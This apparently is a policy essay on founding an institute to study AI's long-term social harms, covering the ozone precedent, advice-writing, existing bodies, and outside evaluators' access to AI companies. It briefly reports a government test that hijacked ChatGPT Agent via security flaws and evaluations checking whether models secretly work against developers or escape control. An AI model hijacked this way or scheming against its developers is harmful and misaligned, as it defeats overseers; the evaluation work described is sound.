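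Disclosure does not help much if nobody can use what companies disclose. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by supplying large amounts of technically complex information. A regulator with five staff might learn less from 10,000 pages of disclosures than from a ten-page form that asks every company the same questions.

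These laws also focus on developers and serious incidents, so they would reveal little about a court that had gradually lost its clerks. An institute concerned with long-term harm could propose a similar duty for public bodies. Each court, hospital and tax office might publish an annual report on the results of its drills without AI. This would be a process rule in Casper and colleagues' sense and would not stop anyone from using AI.

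### How governments acted on ozone

Governments imposed restrictions in stages on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in aerosol sprays and refrigerators, before scientists had proved that the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer.

| Date | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argue that CFCs could destroy ozone | None yet |
| 1978 | Nobody has yet observed a clear loss | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosol sprays |
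| March 1985 | Still uncertain | The Vienna Convention commits countries to cooperate on research but sets no limits on CFCs |
| May 1985 | British scientists report severe seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica | None yet |
| September 1987 | Scientists still dispute the cause of the Antarctic loss | The Montreal Protocol requires developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999 |
| March 1988 | An international panel concludes that CFCs are probably the main cause | DuPont, the largest producer, says it will stop making them |
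| 1990 | Stronger evidence of loss elsewhere | Countries agree to end CFC production, in most cases by 2000 |

The first restriction was comparatively cheap, since manufacturers could use other propellants or pump sprays. The Montreal Protocol required countries to review the science at least every four years, so negotiators could agree on a 50 per cent cut without settling whether it was enough. Early predictions also improved the evidence. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, quoted by Casper and colleagues, write that the prediction of damage "motivated people to check for damage".

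DuPont's conduct shows the weakness of a vague if-then commitment. In the mid-1970s the company promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health, but it did not say what evidence would count or who would judge it. On 4 March 1988 its chief executive still told senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Twenty days later, after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

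AI differs from CFCs in ways that make early action harder. CFCs were a small family of chemicals made by a few companies, and other substances could replace them in most uses. General-purpose AI has far more uses, and governments see it as a source of military and economic power, so each has reason to fear that restraint would help its rivals. Scientists could also measure ozone with instruments on the ground and on satellites, and test a single chemical explanation for its loss. No instrument measures the independence of a country's courts, and a change in it could have many causes besides AI.

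CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades, so each year of delay caused damage that later treaties could not quickly reverse. The effects of publishing model weights or losing professional skills may last just as long, which favours early action. However, people remember the ozone treaties because they succeeded. An institute that cites them should also mention precautions that governments later abandoned, such as the American export controls on encryption, or it will give ministers a biased sample of past precautions.

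### Writing a finding that a minister can use

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* distinguishes two roles experts can take. Issue advocates favour a particular policy and introduce evidence that narrows the government's options, while honest brokers widen those options by introducing diverse views and new scientific findings. An institute can recommend a measure and still act mainly as an honest broker, as long as it shows ministers the other options and the evidence against its recommendation.

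A finding about the courts might read as follows. All the details are invented.

> Dependence on a single AI system has made the courts less able to cope with a long failure. The institute has high confidence in this finding because 14 of 16 courts took longer to resume work in this year's drill than in the first one. It has low confidence in its estimate of the possible loss. Nine reviewers put the chance of a month-long failure by 2031 at between 2 and 30 per cent, with a median of 10. Two put it below 5 per cent because the supplier has never had a failure longer than two days. If they are right, a reserve of clerks would probably cost more than it saved. The median would probably fall below 5 per cent if a second supplier showed that it could run the system within a week, and rise above 20 per cent if any court lost the system for more than ten days. The institute will review this finding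 by June 2027 even if neither happens.

The drills support the direction of the change well but not its size, so the first paragraph treats the two separately. It also gives numbers, since readers attach very different meanings to words such as "likely". The IPCC uses a fixed scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. An institute could adopt the same scale, but should print the percentage beside the word because few ministers will remember the scale.

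The second paragraph gives the dissenters' number, their reason and its consequence for the decision, none of which the minister would learn from "Some experts disagree". Dissent deserves the most space where it would change the advice. If the two reviewers had put the chance at 7 per cent instead of 10, a reserve would still have been worthwhile, and one sentence about their view would have been enough.

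In the third paragraph, the institute commits to changing its mind for stated reasons. The minister can also use those reasons to judge what evidence would be worth paying for. In this case, commissioning a trial with a second supplier might be cheaper than hiring 200 clerks.

The advice should name the official who could act on it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes a version of its research priorities arranged by policy area, such as child safety and cyber misuse, and each area begins with what is at stake. With a similar arrangement, a justice minister could find the page about courts without reading about biological weapons. Her staff will probably shorten that page before she sees it, so the institute should write its own two-sentence version that includes the 5 per cent break-even point and the two dissenters.

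## Setting up the institute: questions, access and independence

To find out whether a country's courts could work without AI, researchers need permission to run drills, several years of funding and the freedom to publish unfavorable results. Whoever provides these can influence which questions the researchers ask. Six existing efforts to study AI's effects, led by a government, a company, a university and international groups of scientists, show how this happens.

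### What existing bodies study

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the closest thing to a government institute that studies AI's effects on society as a whole. Its Societal Resilience Team advises the UK government and began with four subjects: overreliance on AI for critical decisions such as managing an energy grid, emotional dependence on AI companions, fraud and other crime, and instability in the financial system. AISI chose risks that current or near-term systems make possible, that could do serious harm, and that it thought it could track and reduce. A slow loss of citizens' influence would probably not meet the last criterion.

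AISI also funds outside researchers. *Strengthening AI resilience* describes a round of grants that drew more than 300 applications. Over 150 reviewers narrowed these to 82, which an expert panel assessed before AISI chose 20 projects to receive up to £200,000 each. One studies AI agents in judicial decisions, and another studies how to investigate and learn from AI incidents. Grants let AISI cover more subjects than its own staff could, but it expected results within 12 months, so the projects can't follow changes that take longer than that.

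Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute in March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society* (2026). It has about 30 staff from three of the company's research teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. The institute studies four areas: how AI spreads through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems in everyday use, and AI that does AI research. Some of its questions concern a much more distant future than AISI's do, such as what happens to a population's beliefs when many people consult the same few models, and how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion.

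The *International AI Safety Report* reviews existing research. Governments nominate experts to advise its writers, but the writers decide what it says. The report was meant to be annual, but its leaders published an early update in October 2025. They explained that AI was advancing too fast for an annual report to track (linked in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*).

The United Nations has a similar body with a broader mandate, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. At its first meeting, UN Secretary-General Guterres contrasted its scientific role with the policy work of an earlier UN advisory body (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven domains, including economics, security, democracy and child safety, according to Xinhua's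 *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The first comprehensive assessment is due in 2027.

The Singapore Consensus sets priorities for technical research and does not cover research on AI policy. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, including staff of AI developers and government institutes. Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience its fourth pillar, alongside risk assessment, development and control, because a growing number of incidents had shown that preventing harm was not enough. The organisers revised the draft over several rounds to reflect broad agreement, which tends to leave out questions on which companies or governments disagree.

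Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among three unconnected groups would be.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI has the longest time horizon. Its endowment is meant to fund a perpetual series of expert studies. The study also created the AI Index, an annual survey of progress. *Now, Later, and Lasting*, a column by one of the study's founders and its leaders, lists ten priorities for the field. One of them, "Deep Currents", covers slow psychological, social and cultural effects, such as changes in people's sense of agency.

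### Questions that nobody has taken on

The table compares the published agendas with the routes to long-term harm described earlier. A dash means the route is not among the body's stated priorities.

| Route | AISI | Anthropic Institute | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | One Hundred Year Study | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People gradually lose influence | Overreliance, jobs | Jobs, workers' power | Jobs, autonomy | Economy, democracy | Jobs, human agency | – |
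| A small group seizes power | – | Surveillance | – | Democracy, in general | Human rights, in general | – |
| Loss of shared knowledge and judgement | Persuasion, dependence | Shared beliefs, critical thinking | Autonomy | Information | Disinformation, overreliance | Chatbots that reinforce harmful beliefs |
| AI systems escape control | Autonomous systems | AI-driven research | Loss of control | Security | Loss of control | Loss of control |
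| Dangerous pathogens | Dual-use science | Biological threats | Biological weapons | Security | Engineered pathogens | Biological security |
| Military escalation | – | Conflict, crisis hotlines | – | Security | Diplomacy | – |

The agendas are most alike on loss of control and pathogens. Several bodies study jobs, but none lists as a research question whether a government that needs fewer workers and taxpayers pays less attention to its citizens. This is the next step in the theory of gradual disempowerment.

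Seizure of power is the most neglected route to long-term harm. A government institute that studied it would have to ask how its own ministers could misuse automated police. A company would have to investigate its customers and the power of its own executives. An international panel would need cooperation from governments that might resent the inquiry. An institute outside all three could study the subject more freely but would have more trouble seeing the relevant contracts.

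AISI plans to study how individual harms could cascade into wider crises, which partly covers how the routes interact. No agenda includes following the same towns or families for 20 years. None includes a yearly test of whether courts, hospitals and tax offices can still work without AI, although AISI has funded research on how automation affects operators' skills.

University researchers work on some of these questions. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* acknowledges that AISI cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives, so the agenda may omit secret work. A new institute should therefore ask AISI privately before assuming that nobody is working on a subject.

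### Access, independence and legitimacy

| Body | Access to company data | Independence | Openness | Speed | Public legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Good for testing models, but voluntary | Separate from companies, close to ministers | Partial | Fast | Answers to an elected government |
| Anthropic Institute | Best, but for one company | Weak | The company decides | Fast | Weak |
| International AI Safety Report | Mostly published research | Good | High | Annual, with updates | 29 governments back it |
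| UN panel | No special access | Good, if governments respect it | High | First full assessment in 2027 | Members from every region |
| One Hundred Year Study | No special access | Good, because of its endowment | High | Slow | Expert, with no public mandate |
| Singapore Consensus | Through company staff who take part | Mixed | High | Two months from meeting to report | Contributors from 13 countries |

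The ratings are judgements, and some of the differences have little to do with how well these bodies are run. A company gives the most information to people it controls, so the body with the best access is also the least independent. The UN panel has the strongest claim to speak for countries that build little AI. Its 40 members come from every region, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*, but they cannot look up how many people in Nairobi rely on a particular chatbot.

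### When a developer studies its own products

Anthropic earns money when people use Claude, so it benefits from research that makes Claude seem useful and safe. Even if its researchers are honest and every study is accurate, the public record could still mislead. Suppose the company completes ten studies, five favourable to its products and five unfavourable. If it publishes all five favourable studies but only two of the others, 71 per cent of the published results are favourable. Outsiders would have no way to correct for the three unpublished studies.

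Anthropic replies that research on AI's effects, like research on its safety, needs close contact with the most advanced systems. At the launch, it said the institute would use information only developers have and report candidly on what it learns. The institute's findings are also meant to influence the company's decisions and inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees whether the company serves humanity's long-term interests. Outside researchers would rarely have that much influence.

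A study of Anthropic's own workforce supports this reply. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Anthropic was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Nobody outside the company could have measured this, and it is direct evidence on two steps in the causal chains: the loss of training posts and the difficulty of checking AI's work. The study also reported higher output per person, a finding that helps Anthropic advertise its product.

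The close-contact argument is strong for questions about AI research or what people ask chatbots, but much weaker for questions about courts, since a judge's clerk knows more than an AI company about how cases would proceed without AI. A developer's position can also influence how it describes a problem. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, very fast growth makes society far richer but hurts the wages and job prospects of knowledge workers, and the remaining challenge is to share the gains. Under the theory of gradual disempowerment, people could receive a fair share of the gains and still lose their influence.

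Anthropic could reduce the conflict of interest by registering each study before it begins and publishing the results, whatever they are, by a fixed date. Readers would then at least know which results were missing. Anthropic could also let an outside team repeat the most important analyses on the same data.

### The limits of government institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But AISI's remit also widened that year, when it began research on societal resilience.

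AISI says it adjusts its programme as government priorities change. Elected ministers are entitled to direct an institute that taxpayers fund. But a 20-year series of measurements would lose much of its value if a new minister cancelled it in the sixth year, and researchers who expect this may not start one. Official statistics face the same problem. The UK Statistics Authority reports to Parliament instead of to a minister, and an institute's most important measurements could be protected in a similar way.

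Secrecy limits government research too. AISI has to protect details that would help someone build a weapon, and it works with the security services. Secrecy is reasonable for tests of dangerous capabilities, but it would do harm if it spread to studies of unemployment or public trust, because outsiders could not check the results. An institute could avoid this by keeping its work on society separate from any work that needs a security clearance.

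AISI, which describes itself as an independent technical partner to the laboratories, depends on their cooperation to test unreleased models. If it published harsh criticism of a laboratory, it might get less help with the next model, even if nobody had threatened this.

### Four ways to get company data

Voluntary sharing works well when a company benefits from what outsiders find. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI, in an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents the collaboration as a success because it improved the company's security. A company has less reason to volunteer data showing that its users are becoming dependent on its product.

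Legal powers can force a company to share information it would prefer to keep private. The European Commission can already demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, but it does so to enforce the law, and the documents may not contain what a researcher needs. The industry code that accompanies the EU's rules calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code does not define "appropriate", and that evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's Digital Services Act may be a better precedent for a policy institute. It lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society.

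Secure facilities let outsiders analyse data without taking it away. National statistics offices have long done this with tax and health records. A researcher works on the office's own computers, and staff check that the results identify nobody before releasing them. An AI company could similarly let an institute count how many people use a companion chatbot every day for a year without showing it any conversations. The Singapore Consensus includes secure infrastructure for outside evaluators among its research priorities. Anthropic has already released a dataset on how people use Claude, linked from its *Societal Impacts*, but the company chose what to include.

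Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months, can pursue questions that nobody thought of beforehand. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have delivered

Anthropic and OpenAI first argued with evaluators about who would control the evaluators' publications. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Three days later, the talks with Anthropic had reportedly become easier.

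On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had company computers, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access and says METR has the highest. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Company and evaluator | Work or access | Main limits |
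|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | No customer data or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | Reviews the chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
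| OpenAI, METR | Looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Spends six weeks checking the quality of alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Analyses the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

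Anthropic has delivered much of what it promised, but so far only to METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Such a statement helps readers judge a report, but it cannot replace important evidence, such as what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of the company's research speed-up.

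Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four outside groups embedded at OpenAI seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI can also approve the individual members of an evaluator's team. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

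Apollo's terms show how a reasonable-sounding rule can affect what the public learns. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that there was a gap, but not how serious it was.

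Evaluators' financial ties to laboratories raise a separate problem. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant business. METR refuses payment for its evaluations but still depends on developers in other ways. Its *Featured Research* discloses that developers have given it access to models and free use of them, and METR (2026) states that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post about METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

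These arrangements offer a policy institute little of what it needs, because they concern how models behave and how companies oversee them, not how people and organisations come to depend on AI. Even METR cannot see Anthropic's customer data. The institute could reasonably ask for other data, such as yearly counts of how many hospitals use each model and how often they hand over a whole task. Such counts would reveal little about how a company trains its models but something about its sales and perhaps its customers, so a secure facility would be a better place to study them than a desk in the company's office.

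Holding confidential data also makes an institute a target. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later searched METR's systems for weaknesses, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A small institute should collect no more company data than it can protect.

### Who pays and who chooses the questions

If each of 30 staff cost £120,000 a year, including offices and computers, the institute would need £3.6 million annually. An endowment paying out 4 per cent a year would have to be £90 million. Raising that much would be hard but conceivable in this field, since METR obtained commitments of about $71 million in six months. A cheaper arrangement would be a ten-year grant from parliament, with a smaller endowment to protect the long-running measurements. The institute should take no money from AI developers,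 and its staff should own no shares in them.

Independence from companies and ministers would not make the institute neutral. Its researchers may keep their jobs longer if long-term risks look serious, and they may have joined because they were already worried about those risks. The board should therefore include informed sceptics, and someone other than the research team should decide whether a line of work has failed.

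The board could reserve some research time for questions chosen by outsiders. A public panel might choose one, and researchers in a country that buys all its AI from abroad might choose another. Ministries could propose questions but should not be able to veto them, since they could otherwise block research into how a government might abuse automated police.

### A first year with 30 staff

The following illustrative plan focuses on gaps in the existing agendas. None of its five research projects requires a company's permission.

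| Question | Method | Staff | First-year output | Stop or hand over if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long could courts, hospitals and tax offices work without AI? | Drills in 12 organisations | 7 | Baseline figures by month 10 | Fewer than six organisations take part by month 6, or ministries agree to run the drills and publish the results |
| Do falls in hiring and tighter lending make each other worse? | Linked records from 400 towns | 6 | Dataset and first analysis by month 12 | The results rule out an extra loss of more than 2 percentage points in tax receipts |
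| Do governments that need fewer taxpayers become less answerable? | Compare countries before and after they found oil | 4 | Paper and data by month 9 | The results rule out all but a small effect |
| Who can change the instructions of AI systems used by police and soldiers? | Contracts, interviews and public records | 3 | A model audit for parliament by month 8 | The national auditor takes over, or nobody will disclose a contract by month 6 |
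| Which AI capabilities should the other teams plan for? | Published forecasts, scored every quarter | 3 | Four sets of forecasts | After two years they are no more accurate than extending the latest trend |

Of the seven people supporting the research, three would negotiate access to data and keep it secure, two would write advice for governments, and two would run the institute. Recruitment would probably take the first three months. The team running the drills should hire first, because the baseline becomes less useful with every month that an organisation uses AI before its first drill.

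The second project needs the most careful design. Researchers would sort the towns into four groups of 100: towns where only junior hiring fell, where only lending tightened, where both happened, and where neither did. Suppose that, compared with the unaffected towns, income tax receipts were 2 per cent lower where only hiring fell and 1 per cent lower where only lending tightened. If the two effects add up, receipts should be 3 per cent lower where both happened. A fall of 6 per cent would suggest that each change made the other worse, and that ministries studying them separately were missing half the loss.

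Chance differences between towns limit what the project could detect. If receipts in otherwise similar towns typically differ from the average by 5 per cent, the estimate of the extra loss would have a standard error of 1 percentage point and a 95 per cent interval extending about 2 points either way. An extra loss of 3 points would therefore be detectable. An estimate close to zero would rule out an extra loss of much more than 2 points. With only 25 towns in each group, the interval would extend nearly 4 points either way, and the institute could not tell whether to continue. The groups might also differ in other ways, such as how many people work from home, so researchers would have to compare the towns' histories.

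Oil states still need officials and soldiers, so even a clear null result from the third project would not show what would happen if AI replaced them. The institute could then stop collecting evidence about oil without concluding that the risk was imaginary.

The fourth project would probably meet the most resistance, because contracts for military systems are often secret. If the institute could not obtain a contract, it could tell parliament which questions went unanswered and suggest that the national auditor, who may have the legal power to see the contracts, pursue those questions.

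Two of the 12 organisations in the drills could be hospitals in countries that depend on foreign AI suppliers. The hospitals' staff should choose which failure to rehearse, since losing a supplier may worry them more than a technical fault.

Three outside reviewers, one of them a sceptic about long-term risk, should apply the stopping rules at the end of the year. The institute should publish their decisions along with the unsuccessful results. Staff whose project ends should move to another one, because people are more willing to report failure if they will not lose their jobs for it.
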